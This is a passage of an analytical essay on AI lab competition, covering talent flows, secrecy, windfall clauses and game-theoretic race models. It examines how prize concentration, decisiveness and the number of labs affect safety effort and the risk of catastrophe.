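Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Fortune (2026) reports data from the firm Zeki on how many research and advanced engineering staff each lab hires for every one who leaves. At DeepMind the ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. A fast-growing company can have a high ratio even if many people leave, and the figures don't show where anyone went. But a lab that hires 22 people for each one it loses probably learns more from its rivals than they learn from it, so staff moves may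 help the leader, at least while people want to work there.

The flow of talent can also reverse suddenly. In August, the two original technical leaders of Gemini left Google to found a company, according to The Business Times. In February, OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, while it was trying to catch up with Anthropic's agents.

Labs can stop publishing their methods. The training technique in Epoch AI's test came from a public paper, so any lab could read about it and try it. But Anthropic withheld the details of its own acceleration from METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

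If McCandlish is right, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that a rival with a weaker model could use. That advantage lasts only as long as the knowledge stays secret, and every departing employee puts it at risk. If the advantage came entirely from having a better model to do the research, a description of the method would help rivals much less. The redactions are therefore mild evidence that Anthropic's lead, if it has one, isn't yet mainly self-reinforcing.

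Labs also share suppliers. Anthropic rents computers from Google, a competitor, and chips or software that a cloud company develops for one customer can later serve others. Companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI sell training data, and a vendor that works for two labs learns what each is trying to teach its models, even if contracts forbid it to pass this on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers could use information from such vendors to estimate how much labs spend on data, which the labs don't disclose.

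Followers may learn from a leader's success even when its methods stay secret. OpenAI could see that businesses would pay for coding agents without having Anthropic's code. By the spring of 2026 its own coding product, Codex, had more than two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January. Customers also seem willing to switch. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that users readily changed platforms once they found something better. This hurts a leader whose product falls behind, but it would also speed up the collapse of niches if one lab took a permanent lead.

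### What would show that a lead compounds

A lab's progress can speed up without giving it a decisive lead. Suppose a one-point gain takes 100 units of work and a lab can do 100 units a month. A year later, a point takes 150 units, but the lab has hired people and bought chips and can do 300 units a month. It now gains two points a month instead of one, but a rival that raised the same money could keep up.

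*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. A system shows recursive gain if it helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Recursive self-improvement requires this to continue along a sequence of systems. In the example, the work needed to gain a point would have to fall from 100 units to 90 and then 80, including the computing power that the AI researchers use. A lab could check this in its own records. But points on an index aren't equal in size, so a run of points that took less work may only mean that the benchmarks had become easy to optimise.

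Even then, the lead would compound only if rivals couldn't do the same. The most direct evidence would be how long a follower takes to match each of the leader's internal models. If that time grew from four months to five and then seven, while the follower's spending kept pace with the leader's, the lead would be compounding. If it stayed at four months or fell, rivals would be keeping up by copying or rediscovering the leader's advances. Nobody outside the labs can measure this now, because METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. Evaluators with similar access to two or three labs could begin to, if they used the same tests at each.

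Evidence from other markets would have to show the leader in AI research winning customers where it had invested little, against labs that had specialised there. OpenAI gave up its video app in March 2026 to concentrate on coding and business customers. If it returned to video with a small team and a model that AI researchers had mostly built, and quickly beat the companies that had stayed, that would be a good reason to think that leading in AI research decides who wins other markets too.

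## Whether harder racing means less safety

If leading in AI research decides who wins the other markets, labs have a reason to spend more on capability. The extra spending doesn't by itself make a catastrophe more likely. A lab might double its safety work along with its research budget, or it might become more dangerous without spending more, just by moving staff from safety to capability work. How racing affects risk depends on what a lab gives up when it is careful.

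### When a lab gives up speed for safety

Suppose a lab can move some computing power from capability research to safety work. This lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's profits, but it also lowers the lab's chance of winning the race. Call the amount the lab expects to earn if there is no catastrophe its expected stake. A lab that cares only about expected profit makes the move if

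fall in catastrophe risk × expected stake > lost chance of winning × (winner's payoff − loser's payoff)

If three evenly matched labs compete for AI markets worth 100 in total, each lab's expected stake is 33.3, however the 100 is split between the winner and the others. Suppose a safety measure would cut the catastrophe risk by 2 percentage points but also cut a lab's chance of winning by 2 points. If the winner takes everything, the lab gains 0.02 × 33.3 = 0.67 from the lower risk and loses 0.02 × 100 = 2 from the lower chance of winning, so it rejects the measure. If the winner gets 50 and the others get 25 each, the gain is still 0.67 but the loss is only 0.02 × (50 − 25) = 0.5, so the lab accepts it. With the rest split evenly between the other two, the lab would accept the measure as long as the winner got less than about 56.

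If the markets grow to 200 and the split stays the same, both sides of the condition double, so the labs would accept the same safety measures as before. By Tullock's formula, they would spend twice as much on the race.

A lab with something else to lose is an exception. Suppose one of the three also owns a search business worth 100, which a catastrophe would destroy but a lost race would not. Its stake is now 133, so the move gains it 2.67, and it accepts even when the winner takes all the AI markets. If those markets grow to 400, the gain is 4.67 and the loss is 8, so it refuses. If they stay at 100 but losing the race also destroys the search business, the gain is 1.33 and the loss is 4, so it refuses again. A decisive capability that threatens a lab's profitable existing business therefore removes one of the lab's reasons to be careful.

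The more decisive the race, the more a lab reduces its chance of winning when it cuts capability spending. By Tullock's formula, where r measures decisiveness, one of three equally matched labs that cuts this spending by 9 percent lowers its chance of winning by about half a percentage point at r = 0.25, 2 points at r = 1, and 3 points at r = 1.5. So the lab that refused the cut in the winner-take-all market would accept it at r = 0.25, and the lab that accepted it in the 50-25-25 market would refuse it at r = 1.5.

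The condition simplifies by treating survival as nearly certain. If a catastrophe is already likely, a lab has less reason to compete for a prize it probably won't survive to collect, and in the winner-take-all case it would accept the move once the risk passed two thirds. The condition also holds the rivals' choices fixed. If all three labs made the move together, nobody's chance of winning would change, the risk would fall by 6 points, and each lab would gain 2.

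The lab also counts only its own profits. A 2-point fall in risk is worth 2 to the three labs together, and much more to everyone else a catastrophe would harm, but the lab that pays for it counts only 0.67. The risk to others that a lab leaves out is the *hazard externality*.

Finally, the example assumes that the lab's care lowers the risk no matter who wins. If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, that care matters only when the lab wins. In the 50-25-25 market, the gain falls to 0.33, less than the loss of 0.5, so the lab refuses there too. It would accept only if the winner got less than about 43.

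### When the best-placed team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this choice for teams racing to build a transformative AI system. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model in full. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, a disaster happens with probability 1 − s, in which case everyone gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e.

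"Racing to the Precipice" calls e "enmity", because a team may hate to see a particular rival win. For commercial labs, e can instead measure how concentrated the prize is. At e = 1 the losers get nothing, and at e = 0 they do as well as the winner.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win and expect about s − Δ. If it stays in second place, it expects (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore be as safe as it likes, provided that

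s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, and therefore s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety is 0.2 if the losers get nothing, 0.4 if they get half as much as the winner, and 0.8 if they get three quarters. Once the losers get at least 80 percent as much, the leader can take every precaution.

Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster before anyone knows who is ahead. In the table, μ = 1, so the most capable possible team would score no higher if it took every precaution than the least capable possible team would if it took none.

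| Number of teams | Losers get nothing (e = 1) | Losers get half (e = 0.5) | Losers get three quarters (e = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 32% |
| 6 | 86% | 72% | 50% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are then usually closer together. The risk also depends on μ, which measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. With three teams and nothing for the losers, raising μ from 1 to 4 cuts the risk from 75 to 32 percent, because a team that is behind in talent and chips then gains little by skipping precautions. Keeping μ at 1 and giving the losers three quarters of the winner's payoff would cut the risk by the same amount.

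The model assumes that a team with no safety at all is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The direction of the effects is more useful, and concentrating the prize raises the risk in every row.

### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause would reduce prize concentration by contract. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a promise by AI firms to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add it to the race model. The winner donates a share τ of the prize, and both winner and losers value a donated dollar at some fraction v of a dollar that the winner keeps. The leader then behaves as if e had shrunk to

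e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ + τv)

For two firms with μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23 percent, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58 of the value of a safe victory. If the winner donates half and the firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents, the risk falls to 13 percent and the expected payoff rises to 0.67. If the winner instead donates everything, the risk is zero and the expected payoff is 0.80. Firms would want to sign even the full pledge as long as they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more, because the added safety makes up for the lost profits.

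A clause can also work after one firm has taken the lead. Suppose the leader's safety level would be 0.4 without a pledge, and both firms value a donated dollar at 70 cents. A pledge of 68 percent is enough to make the leader fully safe, and its expected payoff doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon an early pledge once they learned their position in the race.

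The weak point is v, which is zero if firms care nothing for the donations. The formula then leaves e unchanged. The clause reduces the value of winning and each firm's expected stake in the same proportion, so no firm has a reason to be more careful. Shareholders may well value a donated dollar at much less than 58 cents. Paying part of the windfall to the losing labs would avoid this problem. In the three-lab example, a winner that gives 25 to each of the others turns a winner-take-all market into a 50-25-25 one.

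The clause also depends on the winner keeping its promise to give up its winnings, but Bova and colleagues note that a firm with a transformative AI system might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They suggest that the clause be binding only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up its winnings while another keeps them.

### Luck, and knowing where rivals stand

Armstrong and his coauthors assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised their model by adding luck. They had in mind states racing for a technology such as a new biological weapon or powerful AI. Two states each choose a safety level, and each unit of safety lowers a state's performance by one unit. The logistic formula, with decisiveness parameter m, turns the difference in performance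 into a chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

For two states that know they are equally capable, the equilibrium safety level is

s = 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1

where e again measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. Decisiveness and prize concentration matter only through their product, as with r and V in Tullock's formula for effort. Halving the gap between winner and loser makes up for a doubling of decisiveness.

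If one state is well ahead, the pattern is less simple. The next table gives the risk of disaster when the loser gets nothing.

| Decisiveness m | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Risk if the states are equal | Risk if one is 0.9 ahead in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 19% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 27% |
| Without limit | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Between equal rivals, more decisiveness raises the risk until the risk reaches its maximum. When one state is far ahead, extreme decisiveness lowers the risk again. At m = 4, the trailing state chooses a safety level of only 0.34 and still wins about a quarter of the time. If the better performance always wins, the trailing state has no chance, and the leader can be careful and still win. The discouragement effect predicts that extreme decisiveness reduces effort in an unequal contest, and it lowers the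 risk here for the same reason.

States that learn they are far apart may therefore compete less, while those that learn they are close may drop their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless decisiveness is high. Armstrong and his coauthors found that information about rivals often makes the race more dangerous, but they assumed a perfectly decisive race. If automated research makes small leads count for more, publishing capability results could make the race more dangerous instead of safer, at least among labs that are nearly level.

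### Pausing or racing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each either pause or race towards superintelligence. Pausing carries no risk, while racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be far more than victory is worth.

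When states are evenly matched and technological uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give the values of C at which behaviour changes.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | A joint pause can hold if C is at least | A joint race can't last if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
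| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Lowering the winner's advantage and making the outcome more uncertain both favour a pause. Between the two values of C, each state does best by copying the other, so whether they pause depends on trust. If W = 1 and C = 5, both states would prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone.

In an uneven race, the leader can also pause while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose W = 1, C = 2, and one state would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it has little to gain by racing. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced.

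Roussel and colleagues estimated the 15 percent from surveys of researchers, and their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They model governments, which can lose a war, so a W close to 1 may be more plausible for governments than for companies.

In these examples, the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe stops the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect on when players deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A catastrophe would hit every player, so it appears in all their payoffs and cancels out of the comparison that determines when they deploy.

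The safety-for-speed condition shows how both results can hold. If a rival would deploy an equally dangerous system next month, a lab doesn't lower the risk by holding back, so the left side of the condition is zero even if the lab's loss in a catastrophe would be a thousand times what it hopes to win. If holding back makes the world safer, either directly or because the rival holds back too, the size of that loss matters.

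### Deploying before the tests are done

Labs also choose when to release a system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two firms, each of which can deploy immediately or spend a period testing. A firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market later if its system proves safe. One source of this advantage is better internal models, which help a lab build its next model faster than its rivals can. This is the same feedback loop that is supposed to make AI research a decisive capability.

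Suppose two firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe, with a probability of 80 percent, or both are unsafe. A market worth 100 opens next year. Firms that enter together split it equally, while a firm that deploys a year before its rival gets 80. Testing would reveal any danger, so waiting would cost the two firms together nothing, whereas deploying now would lose each of them some money on average. If the rival waits, deploying now raises a firm's expected market from 40 to 64. If the rival deploys now, doing the same raises it from 16 to 40. The gain is 24 in both cases, so both firms deploy untested systems if the expected loss from doing so is less than 24. If the early firm got only 55, the gain would be 4, and both would deploy now only if the expected loss were less than 4.

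Choi and colleagues find that premature deployment becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the firms' systems become more alike. If the systems are unrelated, waiting is more attractive because a cautious firm may get the whole market when its rival's system fails.

Competition can also make firms too slow. If laboratory tests reveal little, a firm can best learn whether a type of system is safe by letting a rival deploy it. Each firm may then wait for the other, although their combined earnings would be higher if both deployed. Choi and colleagues find that this happens when the systems are riskier than those that firms rush out, but not so risky that nobody should deploy them. A lab that expects the first release to decide the race would lose by waiting for its rival's results, so a decisive capability would make this kind of delay rarer.

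### How many labs

If the danger comes from whichever system is built first, a lab's precautions protect it less often when it has more rivals. Each of three equal labs has a one in three chance of building that system, and with ten labs the chance falls to one in ten. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

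In Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When few firms compete, AGI has a positive expected value for them and more resources reduce the risk, but beyond a critical number of firms, more resources increase it. Limits on computing power can therefore backfire when only a few companies compete, according to their school, UChicago Harris (2026). Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors while providing support that lets them pursue both safety and capability.

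Beyond the critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose ten firms compete, AGI is 60 percent likely to be catastrophic, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. If AGI is safe, the firm that built it gains 100. Even the winner then expects to lose 20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out expects to lose 60, because the other nine go ahead. If it joins, it has a one in ten chance of winning and expects to lose 56. This may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation but still spend billions on it.

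*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three authors, concludes that more rivals make a race safer. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology, and looser restrictions make it stronger in a Tullock contest. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the least careful player, so the others gain nothing by being stricter, and in equilibrium all are equally reckless. With many players, a small loosening is less likely to change who wins, so each has less reason to loosen.

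Under Polborn's equilibrium condition, two rivals are more dangerous than three only if the most reckless player would gain less from victory than it would lose in a catastrophe. If it would gain more, three rivals are more dangerous than two. In the later model, safety and speed draw on the same budget, whereas in the earlier one restrictions only reduce a player's strength. The later model fits AI labs when they are limited by computing power, and the earlier one fits when the question is what a finished system may do without supervision.

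Polborn also shows that decisiveness can make a race very dangerous even when the prize is small. For any positive prize, there is a level of decisiveness above which all players drop every restriction, even if a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as victory would be good. This happens because loosening restrictions slightly is then almost certain to win the contest.

### When a rival's progress costs profit

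All the models so far have a moment when somebody wins. The two firms in the model of Fudenberg and Koh instead earn profits continuously. As before, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of a firm's full speed. If the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far a firm is ahead of safety research, two boundaries separate the possible outcomes:

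(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Below the lower boundary, the firms can't sustain pacing. Above the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race isn't. Between them, the firms might pace or race permanently.

With the earlier values of α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the lower boundary is 10 percent a year, because pacing together lowers the firms' profit growth by 10 points. The upper boundary applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival that always races. If the firm slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up half a unit of capability a year, worth 25 percent of its profit, but nobody is beyond the safe limit while it leads. If the risk is above 25 percent, the firm gains by slowing down alone. β doesn't appear in this boundary because the rival progresses equally fast whether or not the firm slows down.

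Many profitable niches should soften rivalry, which seems to mean a lower β in this model. But when both firms race, their profits grow at α − β, so a lower β also makes joint progress more profitable. The result depends on whether α falls as well.

| | α | β | Pacing can't hold below | Racing can't last above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivalry | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10% | 25% |
| Rivals hurt each other less | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% | 25% |
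| Rivals hurt each other less, and gain less from progress | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10% | 15% |

At a yearly risk of 18 percent, strongly competing firms might race or pace. If β falls and α doesn't, they can only race, but if both fall, they pace.

A niche with loyal customers probably lowers both α and β. A hospital that stays with its supplier protects that lab from rivals, which lowers β, but the lab also struggles to win hospitals that use other suppliers, which lowers α. Niches would make the race safer if labs could grow only by taking each other's customers, but much of their recent growth comes from new uses of AI, which one lab can find without taking anything from another. This growth keeps α high while β falls, so firms race at levels of risk where they would previously have been able to pace.

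In this second case, softer rivalry does narrow the range in which one kind of failure can occur. Between the two boundaries, both firms would be better off pacing but may race because each expects the other to. The distance between the boundaries is (1 − g)β, which shrinks from 15 points to 5. Below the lower boundary, firms still race because both want to, and the people who would suffer from a disaster have no part in that choice.

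If the risk grows with the distance beyond safety research, a lower β also makes firms give more weight to their later profits. A long race puts those profits at greater risk, which partly offsets the firms' stronger wish to race. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms discount future profits at a higher rate than α − β. With β = 0.1, as in the second row, the discount rate must be above 40 percent a year, which is high for a large company.

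The firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. With strong rivalry, a discount rate of 30 percent a year and a disaster risk of 12 percent, pacing can last only if a rival's internal progress becomes visible within about eight months. At a risk of 15 percent, pacing could survive a delay of almost two years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more cautious about openness because the states in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just makes recklessness more tempting. Firms that choose again every day can use the same information to punish a rival that speeds up, and that threat may deter it.

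### Which results need a concentrated prize

The models can be compared by asking what would happen if losing were as good as winning.

| Model | What measures the gap between winning and losing | If the gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Enmity e | The winner takes every precaution |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Enmity e | Equal states take every precaution |
| Roussel and colleagues | Winner's advantage W | Both states pause |
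| Choi and colleagues | First-mover advantage | Firms don't deploy early to beat a rival |
| Polborn | Value of victory | Nobody gains by loosening restrictions |
| Fudenberg and Koh | None, since there is no winner | Firms can still race |

In the first five, the danger comes from the wish to win, so the race is riskier when the prize is more concentrated and safer when it is shared. This supports the claim that a decisive capability makes labs less careful, as long as the capability takes away what losers used to earn. There is little evidence here of how strong the effect is, because most of the numbers above are invented, unlike those that Gan calibrates to real labs, and the online race experiment never varied how the prize was split.

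Concentration also has less effect when luck largely decides the race. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with two equal states and m = 2, safety is complete even if the loser gets nothing. Conversely, players in Polborn's model abandon all restraint for a very small prize if the contest is decisive enough. Concentration alone is therefore not enough to establish that a race is dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh's model supports a different worry, that labs may outrun safety research even without competition. If β is zero, each lab is secure in its niche and its rival's progress doesn't reduce its profits. Both boundaries are then (1 − g)α, or 25 percent a year with the numbers above, and at any lower risk both labs outrun safety research. They do so because their own progress is profitable and because they consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, not the harm to others.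 Spreading the profits over many niches would not remove this hazard externality. Making labs liable for harm to others could reduce the problem, if a lab had enough money left after a disaster to pay.

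## How much the decisiveness of the prize matters in a calibrated race

Labs may go too fast because they want to win a prize, or because other people bear part of the risk they add. Gan includes both causes in one model of three competing labs and fits it to a detailed scenario, which gives some idea of how much each cause contributes.

### How the model works

Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets 5 percent. The lab chooses a share x for capability research, keeps to it for the whole takeoff period (from the Automated Coder to superhuman AI scientists), and uses the rest to serve customers. At a research share of 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months. Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, and that research speeds up only with the square root of the computing power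 it gets. The length of the period in months, T, then follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50% / x)

A lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent takes 22.1 months, only four months longer, because it does its later research with more chips.

A catastrophe here means losing control over AI. Some of the danger builds up with every month that a capable model is in use, and some comes with each step to a stronger model. Each month of safety research cuts all later danger of both kinds by about 8 percent. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs, and each lab's research contributes a third of the industry's danger.

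Gan adds this danger up as a *cumulative hazard*, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent. The *value of a month*, V, is how much H falls if the labs take a month longer. When all three labs put half their computing power into research, another month lowers H by about 0.11 through extra safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.03 through longer exposure. The net fall of 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

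If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a value B, and the winner also gets a prize Π. A lab that arrives after T months expects

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Π·p + B)

where p is its chance of winning. Here r is the monthly rate at which labs discount future money, 0.25 percent, and has nothing to do with the exponent in Tullock's formula. The chance of winning depends on everyone's arrival dates:

p_i = e^(−κT_i) / (e^(−κT_1) + e^(−κT_2) + … + e^(−κT_N))

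The parameter κ (kappa) measures decisiveness, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, and one that is three months ahead wins 38.5 percent. As with the exponent in Tullock's formula, a value of zero makes the prize a lottery in which a head start doesn't help, and a very high value makes the leader almost certain to win.

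### When a lab accepts a month's delay

Gan sets the prize at three times B. If B is $30 billion, the prize is $90 billion, and each of three equal labs expects $30 billion from the prize and $30 billion from B, or $60 billion in all. If one lab takes a month longer than its rivals, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which lowers its expected payoff by about $1.5 billion, or 2.5 percent. Discounting lowers it by another 0.25 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

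In return, the lab is more likely to survive to collect anything. But its own research causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so when it slows down alone, H falls by V/3. It accepts the delay if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, that is, if V is at least 8.25 percent.

The same steps work for any number of labs. A short delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) per month. Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the lab's expected stake, Π/N + B, gives the proportional loss, κ(N − 1)π/N, where

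π = Π / (Π + N·B)

is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn. Adding the discount rate and multiplying by N gives the rule for accepting a month's delay:

V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

In the baseline, N·r is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent and κ(N − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent, so the hurdle is their sum, about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule sets the same research share for all the labs, a month's delay does not change any lab's chance of winning, and the labs count all of the hazard they avoid. They then accept the delay if V is at least r, or 0.25 percent, which is 1/33 of the racing labs' hurdle.

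The size of the market doesn't appear in the rule. If Π and B both double, π and the hurdle stay the same, whereas in Tullock's formula doubling the prize doubles the effort. This is because labs in Tullock's formula spend money to race, while these labs accept a higher risk of losing everything they own, and the amount at risk doubles along with the prize.

### Doubling what the losers keep

Gan calls B a lab's enterprise value and doesn't mention niches, but B can naturally be interpreted as the value of a safe niche, since a lab keeps it even if it loses the race. If every lab's niche doubles in value to $60 billion and the prize stays at $90 billion, π falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The contest part of the hurdle falls from 7.5 to 5.0 percent, and the whole hurdle from 8.3 to 5.75 percent. Gan doesn't report this case, but his equations give a research share of about 15 percent for the labs and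 a probability of catastrophe of about 58 percent.

The table sets this beside the cases he does report. For the prize shares, κ stays at its baseline value.

| Case | Hurdle for a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (κ = 0.075, π = 0.5) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| κ halved | 4.5% | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| κ doubled | 15.8% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
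| κ zero | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| π = 0.25 (B triples) | 4.5% | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| π = 0.33 (B doubles) | 5.75% | 15% | 25 | 58% |
| π = 0.75 (B falls to a third) | 12.0% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Only the product of κ and π matters, so halving either one cuts the risk by 26 percentage points, almost as much as the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than a year. If the model is roughly right, niches would therefore have a large benefit. Still, tripling B leaves the risk at 49 percent, and even an unlimited B would leave it at 12 percent, because each lab would still ignore two thirds of the hazard it adds.

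Raising κ or π adds only about 6 points of risk, because the labs run out of computing power to move into research. Gan's equations imply that they reach this limit once π passes about 0.57. In the dollar example, a decisive capability would only have to move about $12 billion of the industry's $180 billion from the niches into the prize to reach it. Moving more would not make the labs go faster, because each already spends 95 percent of its computing power on capability research and the other 5 percent on safety, leaving none for customers.

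The number of labs also matters. At the same κ and the same ratio of prize to B, two labs have a hurdle of 5.0 percent and choose a research share of 11 percent, which gives a 53 percent risk. Four labs have a hurdle of 10.6 percent and race at the limit. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard, research shares can fall as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

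### One lab that slows down alone

If one lab adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent on its own, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds everyone.

Rivals may also respond to a little restraint by speeding up, and niches make this more likely. When one of three labs slows slightly, the other two labs' chances of winning rise from a third towards a half. A month's lead changes a lab's chances most when they are near a half, so the rivals gain more by hurrying. But each rival's expected stake has also grown, so the same gain is proportionally smaller. This second effect is weak if most of a lab's value is safe in its niche. With three labs, the rivals speed up if the prize is worth less than three times B and slow down if it is worth more. The baseline is exactly on the boundary,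 so they would speed up if B doubled.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Racing labs face a 75 percent risk, which a common rule lowers to 6 percent. If arrival dates stopped affecting the prize but each lab still ignored most of the hazard it adds, the risk would fall to 12 percent. Measured this way, the contest for the prize accounts for 63 of the 69 points that the common rule removes, or 91 percent.

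Removing the hazard externality first changes the answer. If each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds but still races for the prize, its hurdle is 2.75 percent, it chooses a research share of 3.1 percent, and the risk is 33 percent. The contest then accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap.

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much safety to make up for any loss in its chance of winning. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. Labs slow down a great deal when nobody can gain by being first, but they also do so when they keep competing and count all the harm they cause, so the 91 percent figure alone would overstate the contest's role.

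### Publishing discoveries

Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. All three then work from one shared frontier, so nobody can get ahead and κ no longer matters. The hazard externality disappears too. A lab's research changes the industry's arrival date and hazard, each by a third of what the same effort from all three labs would. Each lab therefore weighs the full hazard of going faster against the full benefit, as a common rule does, and the labs slow to the same pace as under that rule, an average research share of 0.06 percent. Removing only the contest leaves the average at 0.33 percent.

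The AI Futures Project relies on a similar incentive in its plan for published safety research. A company that used that computing power for capability research instead would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

Real labs would publish late, which would restore part of the head start. They would keep some research private, as Anthropic did with the details of its acceleration. Gan leaves out that publication would also reach labs abroad. If foreign labs caught up by reading American findings, American labs would face new rivals.

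### Requiring more safety work

Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, so his model can't show whether a more decisive prize makes labs cut safety work. Risk rises with κ only because the labs go faster. He also calculates what happens if a regulator imposes a larger safety share on every lab.

| Safety share | Research share the labs choose | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
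| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety work leaves less danger ahead, so a month's delay avoids less of it. The hurdle is still 8.3 percent, so the labs speed up until a month's delay meets it again. At a safety share of 25 percent, they put everything else into research and again have nothing left for customers.

The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed, but they raise their research share to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. In the cases Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Requiring more safety work is still worth doing in this model, since it lowers the risk by 21 points at the highest required share, but it doesn't remove the reason for racing. Neither does the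 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

### Where the numbers come from

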